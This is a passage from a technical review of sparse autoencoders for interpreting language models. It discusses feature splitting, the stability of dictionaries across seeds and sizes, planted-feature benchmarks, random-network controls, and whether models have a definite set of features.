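The number of latents in an SAE corresponds to the model order in ICA. A latent in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one, as components of brain scans do when the model order increases. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, which became three latents in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

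Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger SAE only describes the same information in finer detail, as it would if splitting were all that happened. They used "stitching", moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they classified a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every atom in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

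One study compared eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. In the two smallest, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents were novel relative to the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure" and captured something the smaller SAE had missed. The nearest atoms in the smaller SAE had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

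Some of the new latents might come from the change of seed rather than the change of size, since a new seed can also produce latents with no counterpart. Seed is unlikely to explain most of them here, because Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90 per cent of latents recurred across seeds in relatively small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

### Latents made of other latents

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested they were combinations. To explain why an SAE might learn combinations, Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six atoms can describe a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine atoms can have one for every coloured shape, so it needs only one active latent. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even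 though colour and shape vary independently. The diagonal atom for the point (1, 1) was the same kind of artifact.

To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of a large GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE represented each atom as a sum of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To check the decompositions, they gave a language model the descriptions of an atom's meta-latents and asked it to pick that atom from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

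The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest latent direction from a small SAE, the meta-SAE worked almost as well. Many latents in the large SAE can therefore be described approximately as combinations of latents in a small one.

The description is approximate, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A meta-SAE is itself a sparse dictionary, so it would return some decomposition of any set of atoms. Its agreement with small SAEs also comes from applying the same kind of method twice. An atom can point partly towards "scientist" without GPT-2 building its representation of Einstein from that part.

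### What these results show about a canonical set

The stitching experiments show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the meta-SAE shows that many latents in one large dictionary are not atomic. This makes it hard to find the right size, because enlarging the dictionary captures missing information but also produces more latents that combine simpler ones. The results from different seeds show that the latents are not unique even at a fixed size.

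These results don't prove that language models lack canonical features, since an SAE could miss them if its objective rewards the wrong units. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such features exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They advise choosing the SAE size that works best for the task. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends presenting SAE latents as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting their stability across seeds.

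### Training for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that inconsistency is avoidable and that researchers should measure it routinely. They match atoms one-to-one and average the absolute cosine between the matched pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M scored about 0.80, and about five-sixths of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

Paulo and Belrose found a much lower overlap of 42 per cent on the same model, but the two studies used different measures, layers and dictionary sizes. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so we should not expect 0.80 without careful tuning.

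They ranked TopK SAEs above ReLU SAEs, the reverse of the other two studies, possibly because many latents in their ReLU SAEs were almost never active and lowered the average. Among the TopK latents, those active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the most active had 0.96. A researcher looking for a rare feature therefore cannot rely on the overall score.

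Song and colleagues use the theorems on when sparse data determine a dictionary to explain why TopK SAEs are consistent, since a TopK SAE fixes the number of active atoms at k. But real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and for 16,384 latents with 10 active, the theorem they cite uses a dataset of about 10⁷² examples. The theory therefore shows why consistency is possible but does not guarantee it for a language model.

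### Constraining or pooling the dictionary

In the archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues, every atom is a weighted average of data points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This keeps atoms out of regions where there are no data. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from this rule, matched the reconstruction accuracy of ordinary SAEs on vision models and was about as stable as classical dictionary methods. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text activations but could not get competitive reconstructions.

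A constraint can also make atoms more stable without bringing them closer to the features. In the extreme case, an analyst who chose all the atoms in advance would get the same dictionary every time. Fel and colleagues therefore added other tests, such as whether the atoms recover the directions a vision model uses to classify images.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained many SAEs with the ordinary method, collected their atoms, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 atoms that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. A drawback is that the method requires training several SAEs first. Some atoms also became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

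### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

All these scores compare atoms, but two SAEs with identical atoms can still describe the same input differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this with a dictionary that has four atoms in one plane, two along the axes and two at about 27 and 63 degrees. The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair at strength 1 each, and also of the second pair at strength 0.75 each. One encoder could consistently use the first pair and another the second, so a user would see different latents active for the same text.

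Nelson and colleagues therefore define identifiability by both atoms and activities. Let f(x) and f′(x) be the activities that two independently trained SAEs assign to an input x, and D and D′ their dictionaries. The SAEs are nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some reordering and sign change Π gives

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

for almost every input, where ε₁ and ε₂ are small. The definition concerns agreement between runs and doesn't mention the model's true features, so it is a form of stability. Nelson and colleagues call it a prerequisite for finding true features, because two conflicting accounts of a mechanism cannot both be correct.

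They made three changes to a TopK SAE. The first lets activities be negative, because ordinary SAEs often waste two atoms on opposite directions. The second penalises atoms that are often active together but far from perpendicular. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the activities in five steps. They proved that such SAEs are nearly identifiable if reconstruction is accurate, atoms that occur together are close to perpendicular, and the data contain sufficiently varied combinations. After the paper was accepted, they checked the proof by computer, found one assumption too weak, and strengthened it.

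The table shows the results on Pythia 160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it. The last column gives the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of atoms | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative activities allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
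| Penalty on similar atoms | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative activities improved consistency the most. Two runs agreed on about 31 of the 40 active latents, up from about 23, but reconstruction error rose by 7 per cent. The penalty on similar atoms undid part of this gain, although it helped on the vision model DINOv2. The five-step encoder had the lowest error but was less consistent than the original TopK SAE, and it lengthened training from about four hours to five. No version was best at both reconstruction and consistency on real activations. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining inconsistency comes mainly from the optimiser.

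### ICA of word embeddings

ICA avoids the choice of dictionary size if the analyst extracts as many components as the data have dimensions. Researchers have applied it to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran ICA ten times per language on 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words in each of three languages, English, Japanese and Chinese, and tested the components with Icasso.

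Of the 300 clusters in each language, 118 in English, 64 in Japanese and 104 in Chinese scored above 0.8. Most components therefore fell short of this level even without an overcomplete dictionary.

The comparison between languages is closer to a test of reproducibility. Using 6,903 words shared by the three languages, Li and colleagues found 47 groups of components with similar patterns of activity, 26 of which had a member from every language. The groups' themes included fishing, religion, film, mathematics and war. The embeddings came from separate texts, so these components reflect more than one run or one collection of text. They could still come from shared subject matter, since people write about war and religion in all three languages.

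The statistical support is weaker. Li and colleagues selected components with Icasso and then matched them with Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's test, a combination that Hyvärinen advises against. They also entered 118 components per language into the test, although only 64 of the Japanese ones scored above 0.8. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched components were similar enough to accept as matches. The resulting Fleiss' kappa of 0.36 measures how much the judges agreed with one another, not how often they accepted a match, although Li and colleagues report it as fair agreement with human judgment.

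These embeddings give each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas a language model's activations for a word change with its context. Li and colleagues tried to extend the method to BERT, an early language model, but ICA did not converge, which they attribute mainly to too little data. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports more success with newer models that represent whole passages of text. The components of most interest in that study correlated strongly between runs from eight random starts.

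## Dictionaries tested on known features and on untrained networks

Two SAEs can agree and both be wrong, and there is no list of a language model's features to check them against. Researchers have two partial substitutes for such a list. They can make artificial activations from features they chose, which gives them ground truth for every latent. They can also train an SAE where there is little to find, such as on an untrained network, and see which scores fall.

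### Making activations from planted features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each with its own random direction in 768 dimensions. Each activation is a weighted sum of the active features plus a constant, as sparse coding assumes. On average, 34 features are active at a time.

The program draws a Gaussian number for every feature and activates the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. A threshold of 1.64, for example, makes a feature active 5 per cent of the time. Features whose numbers are correlated tend to be active together. The program then arranges 10,880 of the features in a hierarchy, so that "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" cannot both be active.

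Two scores measure recovery. The first is the average absolute cosine between atoms and planted directions after one-to-one matching. The second is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for each latent as a detector of its closest feature. An SAE can do well on the first and badly on the second if its atoms point in the right directions but its latents activate on the wrong inputs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. The best F1 score for an SAE was about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. Matryoshka SAEs detected features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. They train the first few latents to reconstruct the activations by themselves,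 a larger group to do the same, and so on. In every type of SAE, allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong atoms

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using features with no correlation or hierarchy. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

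When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activities across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the features, and the other three types failed because of how they were trained.

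Korznikov and colleagues then made some features thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in language models. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. Leaving out a rare feature adds very little to an SAE's total error.

The two groups disagree about which type of SAE is best. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types with 20 active latents on *SynthSAEBench* data and scored each by the average cosine between each planted feature and its nearest atom. TopK scored 0.64 and Matryoshka scored 0.31, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first for recovery among the five types they trained, which did not include TopK. The studies also used different scores and training settings, and a ranking on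 planted features may depend on either one.

### When the sparsity setting is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described one cause of wrong atoms in an earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). If an SAE must use fewer latents than there are active features, it can reduce its error by mixing features that often occur together.

Suppose feature A points along the horizontal axis and feature B along the vertical one. A third of inputs contain only A (1, 0), a third only B (0, 1) and a third both (1, 1). An SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. With the correct atoms, it reconstructs the first two points perfectly and misses one of the two features in the third, for an average squared error of 0.33. If A's atom is tilted 32 degrees towards B and used for both (1, 0) and (1, 1), the error falls to 0.13, so training will favour the tilted atom. Its cosine with the true direction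 is 0.85, which would still pass the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

If the SAE can use two latents at once, the correct atoms give no error, so tilting them no longer helps. The tilt also depends on how often the features occur together. If each feature were active independently on 5 per cent of inputs, the best tilt would be only about 3 degrees. Training similarly favours mixing features when an SAE has too few latents for all of them, which researchers call feature hedging.

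### When a specific latent absorbs a general one

In the drum and cymbal example, if one process never occurs without another, the sparsest dictionary has an atom for the pair and none for the dependent process alone. In SAEs this is called feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "begins with L" along one axis and "lion" along another, so its activation for the word "lion" is (1, 1). As in the earlier example with this point, a single diagonal atom has a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents. With that atom, the "begins with L" latent does not need to activate on "lion".

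Either way, the SAE reconstructs the word perfectly. But with the diagonal atom, the general latent responds only to words beginning with L that don't have their own latents. If 10 of 100 words beginning with L have their own latents, the general latent has 100 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall. Someone who looks only at the words that activate it would not notice the 10 it misses.

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs. They tested first letters, because a word's spelling determines the correct answer. To check whether a letter had split between latents, they trained a classifier on the best latent for that letter and then on the best two. The second latent raised the F1 score sharply for L but made little difference for N. They then measured how much absorption remained after allowing for such splits. It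 was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at a time. Training for sparser codes favors replacing two latents with one, and a larger dictionary has more room for specific latents.

### What one linear step misses

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE may fail to find the right activities. In the earlier dictionary with two axis atoms and a diagonal atom, the code is unique if only one atom is active at a time. The diagonal latent should then be silent at (3, 0) and (0, 3), which belong to the axis atoms. In a basic SAE, a latent is silent wherever its weighted sum plus a constant is zero or negative. If that holds at both points, it also holds halfway between them, at (1.5, 1.5), where the diagonal atom alone should be active, at a strength of 2.12. No choice of weights can therefore make the latent respond correctly at all three points.

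A method that compares how well each atom fits would choose the diagonal one. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) call the difference between the codes such a method finds and those a one-step encoder produces the amortisation gap, and prove that SAEs have one. A TopK SAE avoids the error in this example because it compares the latents' values, but it can fail when many atoms are active. Suppose 20 of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions are active, each with strength 1. If the encoder weights equal the atoms, chance overlaps will give about 40 inactive features a value above 1, making them look as strong as the active ones.

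Iterative methods can reduce this confusion by subtracting each feature as they find it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with matching pursuit, an iterative method that spike sorters also use. These SAEs had the best reconstruction of any SAE type but recovered the known features poorly. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved while recovery got worse.

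A rough calculation suggests why. The closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions accounts for about 12 per cent of the squared length of any vector. Choosing 20 such directions one after another leaves only about a tenth of the squared length unexplained, even if none of them is a feature. A powerful encoder can therefore reconstruct the data well with a wrong dictionary. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns how well an encoder finds the codes, because matching pursuit here also had to help learn the dictionary.

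### How closely planted features resemble real ones

Planted features are directions that add together, and there is some evidence that real concepts behave similarly. Klindt and colleagues gave an image network a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures approximated the activations for the third. Ten further examples showed the same pattern, which was absent from the pixels.

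The *SynthSAEBench* data also reproduce several results from language models, including the finding that Matryoshka SAEs have good detectors but poor reconstruction. This support is encouraging but only partly independent, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included correlation and hierarchy after earlier work had linked them to SAE failures. They acknowledge that they do not know how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. Some concepts may also need several dimensions instead of one direction.

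Korznikov and colleagues argue that failure on planted features is more informative than success, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work when they do not. This is persuasive only if the artificial data have no more active features per dimension than real activations do. In their test, the number of active features was 20 per cent of the number of dimensions. The figure was about 4 per cent in *SynthSAEBench*, and SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma 2 had 160 active latents for 2,304 dimensions, or 7 per cent. Their simple test may therefore have been harder than the real problem in this respect, although they describe it as easier.

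### Testing single concepts in real models

In a real model, researchers can test individual concepts even without a complete list of features. For sparse probing, they take texts labeled with, for example, a person's profession or the language of the passage, and find the latent whose activity best predicts the label. For two related scores, they switch latents off. Spurious correlation removal tests whether this stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, and targeted probe perturbation tests whether it affects classifiers for one concept without affecting the others.

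Causal editing changes the model's output. In the RAVEL test, the experimenter replaces some of the latent activities for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) proposes validating such scores on *SynthSAEBench* by checking whether SAEs with higher scores also recover more planted features. This check is possible for sparse probing and for the two scores that switch latents off. For automatic interpretability scores, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict where the latent is active. The check would not work for these scores because planted features have no text to describe.

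### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested interpretability scores using untrained networks. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. They then had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE.

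For the largest models, interpretability scores were often very similar for the trained and random versions, as were several measures of reconstruction. The gap was wider for the smallest models. In a further control, the group replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

One explanation for the control result is that even a random network gives the word "Tuesday" a consistent pattern of activity, so an SAE can devote a latent to it and a language model can easily describe that latent. If the input is a sparse sum of atoms, Dz, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the result is (WD)z, which has the same activities z and new atoms. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. Either way, a latent for "Tuesday"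 corresponds to a word in the text, so it need not be an artifact of the SAE's objective, but it is not evidence of what the network has learned.

One measure that did differ between trained and random models was the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which Heap and colleagues used to measure how widely that activity was spread. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but generally stayed low in random ones. Heap and colleagues call this a preliminary measure of abstractness, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

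Tests with known labels gave clearer results. *SAEBench* (2025) compared trained and untrained versions of Pythia 1B. The trained model scored much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but only slightly better on interpretability. The untrained model scored better on targeted probe perturbation, but the paper warns that this comparison may mislead because classifiers on the untrained model were less accurate to begin with. Heap and colleagues cite a study of networks that play chess, where the exact position of every piece is known. SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from the trained network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs because its words are already sparse and meaningful.

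### Dictionaries with random parts

Coates and Ng found that random atoms can support good image recognition. Korznikov and colleagues tried a similar comparison on language models, using a trained network but preventing part of the SAE from learning. One version kept its atoms fixed at random directions. Another let each atom move but required its cosine with its random starting direction to stay at or above 0.8. A third fixed the encoder weights, which determine what each latent responds to. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma 2.

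| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability was almost as high when the atoms stayed near their starting directions (0.88) as with full training (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that the usual scores cannot be used to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

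No single baseline came closest to full training on every score, so "match" is too strong. In 30 comparisons across two models, full training was significantly better all 30 times on variance explained, 21 times on probing and 20 times on editing. Outside this layer, the editing score had little room to show a difference, since every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on a later layer of Gemma 2 and on Llama 3 8B.

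The baselines are also not fully random. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the atom could have learned a great deal. However, tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' view that these scores depend little on the exact atoms.

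For probing, fixing the atoms is a weak control because the encoder, which produces the latents' activities, can still learn. Fixing the encoder is a fairer comparison, and the best single latent then scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 after full training and 0.50 for guessing. Random responses therefore account for more than half of full training's improvement over guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often track a label by chance.

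Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a rejection of SAEs, and recommend reporting the same baselines for every new type of SAE. They also found that TopK, which clearly did best on their planted features, had no such advantage over its frozen versions on Gemma 2.

### A theory that predicts which features return

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) test the assumption that a real model has a definite set of features, whereas experiments with untrained networks and frozen dictionaries test the scores used to evaluate dictionaries. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that the features' directions are distinct enough for the activations to determine which features are active.

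They prove that if the data contain sufficiently varied examples of every combination of K features, the list is essentially unique. A smaller dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must use at least 2K atoms for some of them. Suppose someone often sees a tree beside a sidewalk, invents the word "sidewalktree" for the pair, and drops the words "tree" and "sidewalk" to save space. They can now describe the pair in one word, but they need two, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

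A real SAE has too few latents to cover the whole list, and its reconstructions are only approximate. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that with the right sparsity and reasonably varied data, larger dictionaries recover more of the list, starting with the most common features. They test three predictions on two models that represent passages of text, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

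- Common features should remain as the dictionary grows. About 70 per cent of the latents in SAEs of roughly 4,000 had a match in every one of five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share features that are common in both. Pairs of SAEs shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents, compared with mostly none and at most 15 per cent for PCA.
- A general feature that splits should return in a large enough dictionary. In labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes. Some general features disappeared at medium sizes and came back.

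The third result is the most informative, because the hierarchies come from outside the SAE and absorption would lead us to expect the opposite. But it is hard to refute, because one can always blame a missing general feature on a dictionary that is still too small or a poor choice of sparsity.

The other two results show that much of a dictionary is reproducible, but not that the shared latents are features the model learned. PCA is an easy method to beat here, because its components depend heavily on the particular data. SAEs trained on an untrained network might also share many latents across sizes and texts, because the same words are common in different texts. Testing the same predictions on such a network would show how much of the agreement depends on what the model has learned.

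## Which tests told sources from artifacts, and which can be run on a neural network

Training an SAE on an untrained network is a check that needs no list of true features. Scientists who separated signals from voices, heartbeats and nerve cells used other checks, and most of these scientists could also compare at least a few components with a known source.

| Recording | What was mixed | Ground truth | Passed | Failed |
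|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in a room | Voices and their echoes | Each speaker recorded alone | Voices in simple mixtures | Tracks containing frequencies from both speakers |
| Mother's abdomen | Two heartbeats | Electrode on the fetal scalp | Timing of fetal beats | Shape of the beat in most recordings |
| Photographs | Unknown | None for causes; V1 recordings for filters | Filters shaped like V1 receptive fields | Filters aligned with the pixel grid |
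| EEG | Brain, eye and muscle activity | Electrodes near the eyes and inside the brain | Blinks; two seizures near the surface | Six deeper seizures; ghosts; false bumps |
| fMRI | Neural and vascular responses | Schedules of tasks and inhaled carbon dioxide | Ten resting networks that match task maps | Network-like maps that followed carbon dioxide |
| Gene expression in *E. coli* | Effects of many regulators | Known regulons, binding sites, knock-outs | 61 of 92 components | Merged regulators; six unexplained components |
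| Gene expression in tumours | Gene programmes and cell types | Clinical records, single-cell data | Patient's sex; B cells | A component that followed GC content |
| Probe in the brain | Spikes of many cells | Second electrode on one cell; simulations | 245 of Kilosort2's 415 simulated units | 147 false units |
| Language model | Features, if they exist | Planted features; labels for a few concepts | Some common planted features | Most rare ones; atoms that blend features |

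Researchers reached the firmest conclusions where they could record or manipulate one source at a time. They mostly could not do this for photographs and resting brain networks, and they still disagree about what the components are in those cases.

### Eight criteria and their record

Signal processing offers eight criteria for calling a component a source. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest, judged by these cases.

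| Criterion | Record | Where it misled or was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Separate measurement or intervention | Strongest, but usually covers few components | The scalp electrode confirmed fetal beats from PCA as well as from ICA, so it did not show that independence had separated them |
| Success against a null dataset | Very good at refuting claims | Shuffled scalp maps were too easy to beat, and about 6 per cent of unrelated pairs passed |
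| Agreement between different algorithms | Good at exposing one algorithm's artifacts | ICA and sparse coding both find edges in photographs, but an edge is not a single cause |
| Plausibility score the algorithm does not satisfy by construction | Useful | All eight seizure components looked like dipoles, but six matched the depth recordings poorly |
| Assumptions that match the physics | Necessary | Voltages add at the scalp as ICA assumes, but two seconds of data from 111 electrodes gave false bumps |
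| Reproducibility in new data | Moderate | The GC-content component recurred across tumour datasets because laboratories use similar chemistry |
| Persistence across model orders | Weak | An immune component split into parts that matched three real cell types |
| Stability | Weak as support, useful for rejection | A component of the brain's magnetic field recurred in every repetition, but nobody could explain it |

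The criteria at the top use information that the decomposition did not. Tests of stability and reproducibility repeat the same method, so they miss any error it always makes. A real source can also fail them, as the biting muscles showed. Passing two tests adds little evidence that a component is real if an artifact would pass both. For example, sphering's components would pass tests of stability and dipole shape.

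### Which criteria carry over

Neural networks have two advantages over the classical cases. Researchers can collect as many activations as they like, which should remove the errors caused by short recordings. They can also change one internal quantity and rerun the network on the same text with everything else held fixed, which biologists cannot do with a living cell.

Such interventions are exact, but they identify a feature less clearly than a gene knock-out identifies a regulator. Biologists knew PurR as a distinct protein before they disabled it, whereas an SAE's atom is not known as a distinct object until the SAE is trained. Suppose a model's output responds only to movement along one direction, in proportion to the distance moved. Moving the activations the same distance along an atom 45 degrees away would still produce 71 per cent of the effect. The experiment would show that the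 atom influences the output, but not that the model uses the atom's direction.

The null-dataset test is easier to apply to a neural network. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on GPT-2 and on a version of it with random weights. Many latents from the trained network were stable, meaning they reappeared with a new seed, over a wide range of matching thresholds. The stable share was much smaller for the random network, so SAEs do not produce many stable latents from just any network that processes text. Automatic explanations again did not reliably distinguish the two networks. The comparison does not show that each stable latent matches a feature, because training changes the activations in many ways.

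Any stability test also needs a rule for when two latents count as the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the usual rules can contradict each other even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents can have identical atoms but never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular atoms but always be active together in the same proportion.

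Suppose a latent splits into four equally strong parts that share its atom but respond to different inputs. Each part has a similarity of 1 to the original if we compare atoms, but only 0.5 if we compare activities. The split-half test for EEG requires both scalp maps and time courses to agree, and it makes sense to require the same of atoms and activities when testing latents.

Looking for the same latents in another network tests reproducibility. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on two models that represent passages of text. About 11,000 latents (8 per cent) had a counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. Zhou and Klindt compared individual neurons. In all twelve comparisons between image networks, neurons that were easier to interpret tended to have closer counterparts in the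 other network. The relationship was weaker for language models and not statistically significant between two macaques. Networks trained on similar data can share patterns because the data contain them, much as vascular patterns recur across people.

Checking that a method's assumptions match the physics is much harder for a neural network. Engineers knew from acoustics how voices mix. No comparable theory establishes that a network adds its features together, that the features are independent, or that they can be counted. Some concepts are clearly not independent, since every golden retriever is a dog.

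Researchers cannot record a feature from outside the network. Klindt and colleagues propose interpretability scores as a substitute for knowing the true features, but random networks can also score well.

Without ground truth, it is easy to mistake a property of the method for a property of the network. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives several such properties for sparse coding with the absolute-value penalty and an ideal encoder. One is that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another one is. This rules out a "golden retriever" latent that is active only alongside a "dog" latent, however the network represents dogs, so the absence of such latents is not evidence that the network lacks a hierarchy. Dorrell also found that real SAEs satisfied the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data but violated them more as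 the data became less similar to it. This suggests that a dictionary is partly a summary of its training texts, just as the filters learned from photographs were partly a summary of those photographs.

### Two explanations of unstable dictionaries

Researchers have two explanations for why SAEs trained on the same network return different latents. The network may have a definite set of features that immature methods fail to find consistently, or it may have no single set of features, so many dictionaries describe it equally well.

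Peng and colleagues give the best published argument for a definite set of features, a theorem that even a dictionary too small to hold them all should recover the most common ones. SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different texts, would then differ because each recovers a different part of the set.

Their experiments also suggest that some apparent instability comes from the settings. For example, the latent for words beginning with "a" no longer lost accuracy at medium sizes when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. They also compared SAEs with k-means, which sorts data into a chosen number of clusters. The clusters became steadily narrower as their number grew, but larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones. The argument's weakness is that the theorem assumes a fixed list of features exists, which is the point in dispute.

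*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case against a single set. It examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as temperature, colour, age and the days of the week. The activations for each concept lay along smooth curves or surfaces instead of pointing in a few separate directions. Moving the activations gradually from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the model's predictions gradually, so these shapes affect its behaviour.

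Suppose a network represents hues as points spread evenly around a circle. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point, with at most two active at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives another dictionary that works equally well, but no atom in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any atom in the other. A matching test would show no latents in common, and more data would not help to choose between the dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that different seeds can give different but equally valid descriptions, and that researchers should look for groups of latents instead of single ones.

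This argument probably does not cover every unstable latent, since many of those in GPT-2 respond to fragments of spelling, which do not obviously vary along a continuous scale. Peng and colleagues also reply that curves are compatible with a fixed list of features, because features with correlated activities can produce them. In their SAEs, small groups of latents reproduced the curves for dates and colours.

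The two explanations lead to different predictions about what should happen as researchers improve their methods.

| Improvement | If there is a definite set of features | If there is no single set |
|---|---|---|
| More data | The unstable share falls towards zero | It levels off above zero |
| More seeds | The pooled latents approach a finite list | New latents keep appearing, but groups of them cover the same subspaces |
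| Larger dictionary | Common latents persist and splitting eventually stops | Latents keep dividing |
| Better inference of activities | Separate runs converge on one dictionary | Reconstruction improves, but the runs still differ |

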